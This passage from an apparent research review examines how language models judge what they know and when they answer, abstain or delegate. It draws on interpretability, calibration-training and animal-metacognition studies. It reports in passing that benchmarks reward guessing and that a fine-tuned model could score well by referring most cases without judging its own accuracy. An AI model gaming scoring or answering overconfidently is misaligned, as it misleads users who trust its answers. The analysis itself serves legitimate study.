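Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, developed this account for judgments of learning. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words and rate how likely they are to recall the second word when they later see the first. Their ratings are moderately accurate. The direct-access view explains this by proposing that people sense the strength of the memory, which also determines whether they recall the word. On Koriat's cue-utilization view, people rely on signs that usually accompany good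 recall, so their ratings are only as accurate as those signs.

Some of these cues are intrinsic to the material, such as how closely the two words are related. Others are extrinsic and concern the conditions of study, such as how many times the person saw the pair. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own processing, such as how easily a word comes to mind.

Anyone can see the intrinsic cues, which is why one person's ratings partly predict what another person recalls. Moran and Whiting found a similar pattern in language models, whose replies about what they could answer largely followed a shared scale of difficulty. In Koriat's experiments, repeated study made people's ratings depend less on the difficulty of the pairs. The ratings better separated the pairs each person would recall from those they would forget, but people also became underconfident, which worsened calibration. Koriat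 attributes the better separation to a shift toward mnemonic cues, which reflect a person's own history with each pair.

### When familiarity misleads

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, repeatedly gave people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. People had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was too little time to find the answer first. They usually chose well. But when the researchers changed a problem's operation, for example from multiplication to addition, people were just as likely to think they could retrieve the answer, although they had never learned it.

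Perhaps these people had begun to recall the answer to the old problem. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this by making some problems familiar without teaching the answers. People answered these problems only two of every seven times they saw them; the other five times, the screen went blank as soon as they chose between retrieving and calculating. The more often people had seen a problem, the more often they chose retrieval, even after the researchers accounted for how often they had answered it. Yet seeing a problem more often did not make their correct answers faster.

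Choosing retrieval without knowing the answer wasn't always a mistake in this experiment. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5. About 90% of calculations were right, so calculating was worth about 4.5 points on average. Retrieval was therefore the better choice whenever it had more than a 9% chance of success. The evidence against direct access is that familiarity predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices lost points. Familiarity was also a useful cue overall, because about two-thirds of retrieved answers were correct.

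Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used word pairs to separate the two influences. Showing people the first word beforehand strengthened their feeling of knowing the second but didn't improve recall. Having them generate the second word improved recall but didn't change the feeling. With general-knowledge questions, though, seeing either the question or the answer beforehand strengthened the feeling, so familiarity with the question isn't the only cue. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first and that, if it is high enough to prompt a memory search, what comes to mind then adds to the feeling.

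### Internal cues and surface cues

Koriat's account complicates the contrast between using confidence and following a rule of thumb. Intrinsic cues are surface cues, since an outside observer can see them. Familiarity is an internal cue, since whether a name is familiar depends on who is reading it. The table gives rough equivalents for a language model.

| Kind of cue | Example for a person | Rough equivalent for a language model | Can an outside observer see it? |
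|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | How closely two words are related | The topic, length or answer type of a question | Yes |
| Extrinsic | How often the person studied the pair | How often the training text stated the fact | Yes, with access to the records |
| Mnemonic | How easily the answer comes to mind | Activity inside the model in response to a familiar name | Not from the question alone |

Familiarity meets the definition of a confidence signal because it helps predict whether an answer is right. Someone who answers only when a question feels familiar is using a heuristic, but they are also monitoring their own state, even if crudely. Inference from cues and self-monitoring can therefore overlap.

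Even an internal cue can be about the wrong thing. A model can recognize the numbers in a problem without knowing the answer, just as it can recognize a person's name without knowing their birthday. Surface cues can be even worse, and some models in Ackerman's study delegated numeric questions even though they were relatively good at them.

### Recognizing a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found something like name familiarity in two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into a few features from a much longer list. Many of these features respond to a recognizable property of the text.

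The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they then computed

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that responded to every known name and no unknown one would score 1. To find a general feature, the team chose the one with the highest minimum score across the four categories, then did the same for unknown names with the subtraction reversed. In the smaller model, the known-name feature responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine".

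Both features affected whether the chat version of this model answered. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, while strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. These changes were about twice as large as the activations, so they are weak evidence of the features' normal role. By comparison, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with changes of at most 6%. The team got better evidence by removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, after which the model declined much less often.

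The features also seem to affect recall. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name when retrieving facts about it. The features had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, the model leaned toward "Yes", and steering changed this only slightly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, declines to answer by default. Features that lead it to decline become active for almost any user's question, and features for known names suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but replies that it can't find a record of an athlete called Michael Batkin. Artificially activating the known-name features makes it assign Batkin a seemingly random sport. These features are only part of the mechanism, however. The artificial changes had to be much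 larger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### A familiar name with an unknown fact

When a user asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Haiku declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

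The error seems to begin when Karpathy's name activates some of the known-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's does. These features weaken the model's default of declining to answer, even though it hasn't learned a correct title. Once the model starts to answer, it has to produce a title, and because it has learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible choice. If one title fits much better than the others, it can get a high token probability, which makes the error look confident. Strongly suppressing the known-name features made Haiku decline instead.

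Familiarity can look like an excellent confidence signal until a test includes many questions where it doesn't match whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a test has 50 questions about names a model recognizes and 50 about names it doesn't, and the model answers 80% of the first group and 10% of the second correctly. A signal that depends only on whether the name is familiar will be high for 40 of the 45 right answers and 10 of the 55 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. The model will also be perfectly calibrated if it states 80% confidence for familiar names and 10% for the others.

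Now suppose the model gets 100 questions about obscure facts involving familiar names, and can answer only 20 of them. The familiarity signal is the same for every question, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model states 80% confidence each time and is wrong 80 times. It still bases its confidence on familiarity, but familiarity no longer predicts whether it knows the answer.

To avoid these errors, a model needs a signal about the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the activations of an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, just before it answered. They used only questions that the model had chosen to answer. One feature, which also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. So the model gave wrong answers even though its activations contained information that could have helped identify them. But some of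 the names were probably more familiar to the model than others, so this feature may partly reflect weak recognition of the name instead of doubt about the fact.

### Written confidence as a cue

Reasoning models also take cues from their own written reasoning. Anyone could write the sentence "I do not feel confident in my answer", though it appears to report an internal state. In the experiment described earlier, Saxena and Upadhyay inserted this sentence, or one expressing confidence, near the end of a model's reasoning. One Qwen3 model had already worked out that Gandhi couldn't have watched the television series *Bonanza*, because he died in 1948 and it began in 1959. After reading the inserted sentence of doubt, it searched the web to check the dates.

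The researchers call a model's response to these sentences its nudgeability, and measure both its sensitivity and its targeting. Sensitivity is

S = delegation rate after doubt − delegation rate after confidence

Targeting concerns decisions that differ from those the model made without an inserted sentence. A change is well targeted if the model switches to delegating a problem it failed without help, or to answering one it solved. The targeting lift is

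L = share of changes that are well targeted − share expected if the changes fell on problems at random

The random share is usually not 50%. For example, if a model answers every problem itself and can solve 70% of them, only 30% of random switches to delegation will be well targeted.

The open-weight models had a median sensitivity of 20.6 percentage points but a median lift of only 2. Some models did much better or worse. The table gives examples from MuSiQue, where models combined facts from supplied passages, and StrategyQA, where they answered yes/no questions and could search the web.

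| Model and task | Sensitivity (points) | Well-targeted changes | Expected at random | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 14.0 | 58.2% | 39.4% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 38.3 | 37.2% | 30.4% | +6.8 |
| Gemma4-31B, StrategyQA | 17.3 | 44.1% | 33.0% | +11.1 |
| Gemma4-E2B, MuSiQue | 24.2 | 36.9% | 44.7% | −7.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 66.5 | 29.1% | 29.5% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, StrategyQA | 70.0 | 47.7% | 48.8% | −1.1 |

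Qwen3-4B was the most selective, and Qwen3-14B also had a positive lift on MuSiQue (5.2 points). Gemma4-E2B tended to change its decision on the wrong problems. The 95% interval for the lift excluded zero in seven of the 22 combinations of model and task, and the lift was positive in six of those seven. About one of the 22 intervals would exclude zero by chance alone, so some models were probably selective, but none was clearly selective on both tasks.

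For models with very high sensitivity, a lift near zero partly follows from the definition. A model that always followed the sentence would change every decision it could, so its lift would have to be zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came fairly close to this on StrategyQA, so its low lift there mainly reflects how rarely it didn't follow the sentence.

The sentence "This is the answer I arrived at", which expresses neither confidence nor doubt, usually had little effect, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's delegation rate on StrategyQA by 31 points compared with adding nothing. In 16 of 18 comparisons, a first-person statement of confidence or doubt affected delegation at least as much as the same statement about an expert. These results don't show whether the models respond as strongly to doubts they write themselves.

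### Self-reports that the input could explain

Cues in the text may also explain some apparent successes at introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states. In one, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 short descriptions of behavior, some of it immoral. They trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the immoral descriptions from the others, and labeled each description by its probe score. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions, which seemed to require access to its own activations.

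But the labels also followed the moral content of the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral categories before training the probe, so its scores still came from the activations but no longer matched the text's meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This suggests that the model had relied on meaning, though an arbitrary pattern may also be harder to learn from a few examples.

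In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence for a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured from each model's activations how strongly it held the true and false beliefs, and asked the model to predict each strength as one of three levels. Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted the strength of the true belief 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifier, which saw only representations of the two names ("France" and "Rome") from before the model had processed them in context, was right 57% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 46% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the useful cue was how common the names are.

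The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models saw 30. The comparison shows that the names contained enough information for the task, but not that the models relied on them.

The team also repeated an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that tests whether a model can detect when a researcher has inserted a "thought" into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some insertions and rarely reported one when nothing unusual had happened. But they also reported insertions when the prompt merely told them that they were obsessed with a topic. Even when they could choose "prompt manipulation" as an answer, they didn't reliably distinguish these prompts from real insertions. Their reports may therefore have depended on a general cue that something was unusual.

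An accurate self-report is weak evidence that a model has access to its own states when the input contains the same information, though none of this shows that models lack such access. Name familiarity raises the same problem, because a feature that responds to well-known names may mostly track how often they appear in text. Although the feature is inside the model, an observer could predict much of what it does from a table of word frequencies.

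## Why a model might rely on a rule of thumb

A model may answer a question because a name looks familiar, or delegate because the question asks for a number. Training may have rewarded the habit, the model's internal signal of what it knows may be too poor to follow, or that signal may have no effect on the decision. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations. More than one may be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about what would change its behavior.

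### Grading that rewards guessing

In 2025, Adam Kalai and three co-authors argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests reward guessing. They first argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, can't reliably teach it many facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

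Later training could teach the model to leave such questions blank, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". With this scoring, the answering threshold is zero, so a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday adds 1/365 of a point to the expected score.

Suppose a model knows 60 answers on a 100-question test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40 and an expected 70 if it guesses. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, guessing lowers its expected score to 60 + 10 − 30 = 40. The paper found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

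If grading is the cause, changing the reward during training should reduce guessing, and models should err by answering too often. Many models do, but many of those tested by You et al. asked for help even when asking could only lose points. Grading also doesn't explain why a model would delegate numeric questions in particular. And a model that had learned to reason about scoring would abstain when the prompt stated a large penalty. The models tested by Wang et al. hardly abstained, so they seem to answer out of habit rather than from an understanding of how scoring works.

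### A disposition from post-training

Grading is only one way that post-training could make a model inclined to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores the language model's responses during training and so passes on the raters' preference. Post-training could also make a model too cautious, so it could explain why some models answer too readily and others not readily enough.

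This explanation predicts that a model's threshold will change during post-training even if its ability to rank its answers doesn't. The evidence so far mostly concerns calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward, much like the open models that Moon tested. These results show that post-training changes a model's confidence, but they don't show that it changes how the model uses that confidence.

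The OpenAI models that Ackerman tested shared a bias toward answering, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found very different thresholds within model families. That variation doesn't refute the explanation, because two models from one provider may have had different post-training. A better test would track one model's decisions through successive stages of training.

A general disposition also can't explain why a model treats some kinds of question differently from others.

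### Imitating a typical respondent

Language models learn to predict what people write. A model that must either answer a question or delegate it might therefore predict what a typical person would do, instead of basing the choice on its own state. Ackerman designed the Delegate Game partly to discourage this, but still saw "a strong propensity for models to 'play a part'". His main evidence is that delegation closely followed surface cues and the models' estimates of how well an educated person would do.

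If models imitate people, their decisions about when to delegate should depend on what people find hard, even where the models find different things hard. This may be why they delegate numeric questions. People struggle to remember exact dates and quantities, so a model that imitated people would delegate questions about them even if it was good at answering them.

The estimates of human success are harder to interpret. A model asked how many people know a fact may base its estimate partly on how easily it can produce the fact. The estimate would then partly reflect the model's own confidence, and its link with delegation would be partly evidence of self-monitoring. Ackerman controlled for entropy, but entropy is an imperfect measure of that confidence.

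### Relying on cues because the signal is noisy

Relying on a cue can also be the best policy. Suppose a model has two estimates of how likely it is to be right, expressed on a scale such as log-odds. One, x, comes from its internal signal and has an error variance of 4. The other, y, comes from a surface cue and has an error variance of 1. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, and the errors are independent. If the model combines them as wx + (1 − w)y, the error variance of the result is

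V = 4w² + (1 − w)²

The combined estimate's error variance is smallest when its derivative, 8w − 2(1 − w), is zero, which gives the signal a weight w of 0.2 and the cue a weight of 0.8. In general, each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the estimate's error variance, so the method is called inverse-variance weighting. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the cue alone and 4 for the signal alone. A model that made the best use of both would seem to follow mostly the cue.

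The calculation assumes that the model knows how reliable each estimate is and wants to minimize its average squared error. The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If the two errors have a covariance of k, the best weight for the signal is

w = (1 − k)/(5 − 2k)

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors makes k equal to 1 and the weight zero, so the model should ignore its signal. Such a correlation is plausible because a question that looks easy but contains a trap can cause errors in both the signal and the cue.

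On this account, a model should rely less on cues as its signal improves, and should always treat a cue that predicts success as a sign of success. The misdirected cues in Ackerman's study count against the second prediction, since even a model with a very noisy signal has no good reason to delegate a question because it belongs to a type the model is good at. Some of these cases may be less irrational than they look. A cue can correlate with higher accuracy overall but with lower accuracy once other cues are held constant. A model may also have learned a cue from text in which it was valid.

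The routing results of You and colleagues support this account, because their external rule performed no worse when it used average accuracy instead of stated confidence. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) reports a related limit in the open-weight model gpt-oss. The confidence the model stated before attempting a problem predicted whether a single attempt would succeed, but low confidence didn't indicate which way of working with other models would solve the problem, or whether any would.

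In the same study, however, other capable models predicted gpt-oss's success less accurately than gpt-oss itself did. Its own estimates therefore seem to have contained information that those models couldn't get from the problem, so ignoring those estimates would discard useful information.

### Failing to combine the inputs

A model may have a usable confidence signal and the payoffs, but fail to work out what they imply. If so, it should still make mistakes when the prompt states every number, but fewer when it has room to calculate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this by telling models the accuracy of a simple prediction rule and that a wrong decision costs four times as much as referring the case to a person. Acting on a prediction with accuracy p then has an expected cost of 4(1 − p), compared with 1 for referring the case, so a model should act only if p is at least 75%. The table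 shows how often two models made the better choice.

| Model | Cost stated? | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 64.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 75.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without a stated cost are weak evidence for or against this explanation, because the model could not know from those prompts that the threshold was 75%. When the prompt did state the cost, more reasoning improved Qwen's choices by 15 percentage points and GPT-5-mini's by 11. This supports the explanation, as do the numerical choices of the models that You and colleagues tested.

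DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. It made the right choice almost every time, even on a set of film preferences left out of the training. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. But four of the six cost ratios in training require a threshold of at least 87.5%, and the models' average accuracy was only 75% to 80%. If the test used a similar mix, a model could score well by referring most cases, without knowing how accurate the predictions were. The training had taught the model to apply a formula but had not taught it to judge its own accuracy.

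A failure to combine inputs can explain a badly placed threshold, but not a preference for misleading cues.

### A signal that forms too late

A language model's activations at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the model's confidence in an answer forms only once the answer is complete, the model can't use that confidence to make a decision before answering.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for where stated confidence forms, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer and then a request for a rating. Steering the activations at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma gave its rating, had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the last token before the answer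 had no effect.

The team also copied the line-break activations from an answer Gemma had rated low into its processing of an answer it had rated high. The high rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Gemma apparently assesses an answer as soon as it is complete and stores the result before it processes the request for a rating.

A model that decides whether to delegate before it answers would be deciding too early to use this stored assessment. If this explanation is right, models should choose better when they answer first and decide afterward. Kumaran's study of Gemma 4 is consistent with this, since most of the information about whether the model would stand by its answer appeared only after it had answered.

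But in the abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's activations just before it answered already helped predict whether it would later abstain. Activations from before it had read the options helped much less. Timing may therefore matter less in multiple-choice tests, where the options give the model something to assess, than in open-ended questions.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for deciding whether a model should solve or delegate open-ended mathematics problems. It scores these decisions by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights both choices equally, so always solving scores less than 0.5. For the small model Qwen3-4B, methods that used only the problem reached at most 0.57. Methods that first generated one or more answers and measured the model's uncertainty about them reached 0.75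 to 0.78. We would expect this if the useful signal forms late. After reinforcement learning, however, the model reached 0.80 by deciding before it attempted a solution, so it could learn to predict its success without an answer to assess.

### What training changes

Each explanation implies a different remedy, so training can show which one is right. But decisions could improve because training created a new signal, connected an existing signal to the decision, or taught the model a better rule of thumb. If training only connected an existing signal, measurements of the untrained model should already reveal a signal about as good as the trained model's. If it taught a rule of thumb, an observer who sees only the questions should be able to predict the model's success about as well as the model can.

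Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the other version, the model also stated a confidence q, and the reward was

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. Without the first term, it could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

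The model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The table shows how well different sources of confidence performed on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New datasets: AUROC | New datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
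| Ordinary, token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right with a calibration error of 0.37, so it must have stated a confidence of nearly 100% almost every time. The same is true on the new datasets, where it got 54% right with an error of 0.46. With the calibration reward, accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same (62%), but stated confidence became informative. Since both versions started from the same model and used the same questions, this is good evidence that the reward affects how a model expresses doubt. The study didn't test whether the model also abstained more sensibly.

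On HotpotQA, training may only have connected an existing signal to the model's stated confidence, because the token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model already separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the new stated confidence did. The model may also have learned a rule of thumb, which was to state low confidence whenever a relevant passage seemed to be missing. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the questions, and any reader could check for that. On the new datasets, though, stated confidence did clearly better than the token probabilities or the classifier, so the model had learned something that carried over. The advantage was smaller when the model trained on mathematics, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 on new datasets and the alternatives had 0.52 to 0.57.

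In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on trivia. A model answered a question in one conversation and, in another, answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knew the answer. It earned one point for a right answer and another if its "Yes" or "No" matched whether the answer was right. The team made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, then moved the model's weights toward those of the copies that scored best.

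They measured self-knowledge with

d′ = z(share of right answers with "Yes") − z(share of wrong answers with "Yes")

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that says "Yes" equally often in both cases scores 0. Training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is about the score of GPT 5.2 (0.94). The team's figures imply that this Qwen model said "Yes" for about 58% of its right answers both before and after training, while the share for wrong answers fell from 50% to 23%.

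The untrained models' probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, which suggests that training built on an existing signal. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to about 0.75. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the smallest model produced about three-quarters of its gain in d′. This is consistent with training making a small adjustment that connects a signal to the reply, but the largest changes might produce most of the gain regardless of what the model had learned.

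To test whether self-knowledge carried over to abstention, the team used a new prompt that let the models reply "I don't know". They counted a reply as appropriate if the model answered correctly or admitted ignorance when it didn't have the right answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, appropriate replies rose from 60.1% to 66.8%, but correct answers rose from 49.5% to 56.9%, so appropriate admissions of ignorance stayed at about 10% of replies. The improvement carried over to abstention only in the 3-billion-parameter model, where these admissions rose from 24% to 37%.

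The team also tried to rule out familiarity as an explanation. They taught the smallest model facts about invented events, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity from pretraining can't explain this rise. However, the model had studied half of the question-and-answer pairs and got about half of the test questions right, so it may have recognized the questions it had studied, which would still be a crude internal signal.

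Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tried more directly to connect a model's stated confidence to its own state. Their main reward depended on whether the confidence a model stated for each sentence matched how consistently it made the same claim in other sampled answers. Responses with a good match received a higher reward if the model had also predicted how good the match would be. After training on one dataset, the models stated their confidence more faithfully across ten tasks. A rule of thumb, such as stating lower confidence on questions that look hard, could still produce some of this improvement, since models tend to be less consistent on those questions.

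If training connects a general signal to a model's output, the benefit should extend to other ways of asking about confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B either to rate their confidence in one answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on ratings raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on grade-school mathematics from 0.53 to 0.76 and also helped, though less, in new subjects such as medicine and law. However, training on either task didn't reliably improve performance on the other, perhaps because each taught a separate way of producing the required reply. But in the earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B, training on delegation did improve stated confidence, so whether the benefit transfers may depend on the model or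 the pair of tasks.

Yang and colleagues' training suggests that models can do more than connect an easily read signal to their decisions. They rewarded models for deciding correctly whether to solve or delegate a problem, based on five earlier attempts at it. On mathematics, the trained Qwen3-4B averaged a macro-F1 of 0.85 over three runs, compared with 0.71 for a separate probe that left the model unchanged. The trained model also kept its ability to solve problems. *DiSRouter* (2025) reports that models trained to accept or reject questions were better than an external router at identifying which ones they could solve.

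The trained model may still have learned mostly about the problems rather than about itself. Yang and colleagues drew their mathematics problems from a grade-school set, a harder set and a competition for strong high-school students, so recognizing the type of problem would help a lot in deciding whether to solve or delegate it. Another of their training methods shows how this can happen. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on science questions to output only the word for solving or delegating, its ability to answer the questions fell to about a fifth of its original level, yet its decisions increasingly matched what the original model could solve. It had learned which questions were easy for the original model and kept choosing to solve them after losing the ability. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept their abilities, so the same check can't show whether they had learned anything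 different.

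## How to tell a rule of thumb from adaptive self-monitoring

A model that has learned which questions are easy can make the same choices as a model that monitors its own state. Adaptive self-monitoring means using information about one's own state in a way that carries over to new tasks and adjusts to payoffs. The problem of distinguishing it from simpler habits first arose in psychologists' research on animals, and many of their controls also suit language models.

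### Opt-out tests and their critics

In an opt-out test, an animal either attempts a task for a reward or declines it. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, describe a macaque named Murph who judged how densely white dots filled a box on a screen. Murph got food for calling the lower 30 of 60 density levels "sparse" and the upper 30 "dense", and a timeout for each mistake. A third response skipped to the next trial without food or a timeout. Over about 3,000 trials, he skipped mostly near the middle of the range, where the judgment was hardest. People often do the same and explain that they felt unsure.

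Critics reply that Murph may simply have learned to avoid the middle densities because they had led to timeouts. Smith and colleagues built a model of this kind, in which the animal makes whichever response it has the strongest tendency to make. The tendencies to respond "sparse" and "dense" are strong at the ends of the range and weaken toward the middle, while the tendency to skip is the same at every density. With only two adjustable numbers, the model predicted Murph's response rates with an average error of less than 0.02.

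This close fit doesn't show that the critics are right. In a rival model, also with two adjustable numbers, the monkey monitors its uncertainty and skips whenever the density seems to lie between two cut-offs. If skipping is the strongest response between levels 24 and 36 in the critics' model, a self-monitoring monkey with cut-offs at 24 and 36 would make exactly the same choices, and no number of trials on this task could tell the two models apart.

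Researchers therefore stopped rewarding animals for skipping, tested memory instead of visible features, and withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials. *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* reports that monkeys still declined the hardest trials when they moved to a new task with feedback only after each block. Le Pelley (2012) argued in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning could explain that result too.

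### Choosing before the test appears

In 2001, Robert Hampton made monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before they could see it. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between the test and a less attractive food it could have without a test. Since the test wasn't on the screen yet, the monkey couldn't base its choice on how hard the test looked. The monkeys declined more tests after long delays, according to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that they were also right more often on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

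The delay is a cue that anyone could observe, so a monkey might have learned to decline whenever the wait was long. Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests at the same delay helps to rule this out. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time after a long delay, and otherwise guesses among four pictures. On forced tests it will be right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. If it declines half the tests just because the delay was long, it will still be right on 62.5% of the tests it takes, but if it declines the tests for which it has forgotten the picture, it will get all the others right.

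This comparison doesn't exclude every simpler explanation. For example, a monkey might have learned to decline after looking away from the picture. Still, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their thinking, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. Hampton (2019) concludes that some metacognition in macaques and other monkeys appears to depend on introspection of private mental states.

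Animal researchers had also already identified a problem that affects the Delegate Game. When declining competes directly with answering, an animal may decline just because no answer attracts it strongly, which Subias and colleagues call response competition. The token for delegating competes with the answer letters in much the same way. Ackerman's remedy, having the model decide first whether to delegate, resembles Hampton's. It has a drawback for language models, because some of their information about an answer seems to form only after they have produced it or seen the options.

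A deeper objection is that an animal can be unsure without knowing that it is unsure. It might just avoid whatever makes it anxious. Opt-out tests can't rule this out, but the objection matters more for claims about self-awareness than for claims about whether an animal declines the right tests.

### What an outsider could infer

You can usually tell that you are hungry without watching your own behavior, whereas other people have to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) instead proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helped to cause the description.

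*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct report caused by the state it describes isn't enough for introspection. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but this isn't introspection. The paper proposes that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could using the same amount of computation or less.

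The condition about the amount of work matters because outsiders can learn a great deal about a model by sampling a hundred of its answers or training a probe on thousands of graded ones. A model that reported its chance of success equally well in one short reply would still pass. But it would fail if a second model of the same size could judge its chances just as well by reading the question.

Song and colleagues applied the criterion to sampling temperature, a setting that flattens a model's token probabilities as it is raised. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote sentences at low and high temperatures, then guessed which temperature had produced their own sentences and each other's. The models were no better at judging their own sentences than at judging others', and neither kind of guess beat chance.

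This demonstrates the method clearly but provides little evidence about confidence. Temperature changes the probabilities after the network has computed its logits, so information about temperature reaches the network only through the resulting words. Confidence depends on the network's computation, so a model may be able to use it.

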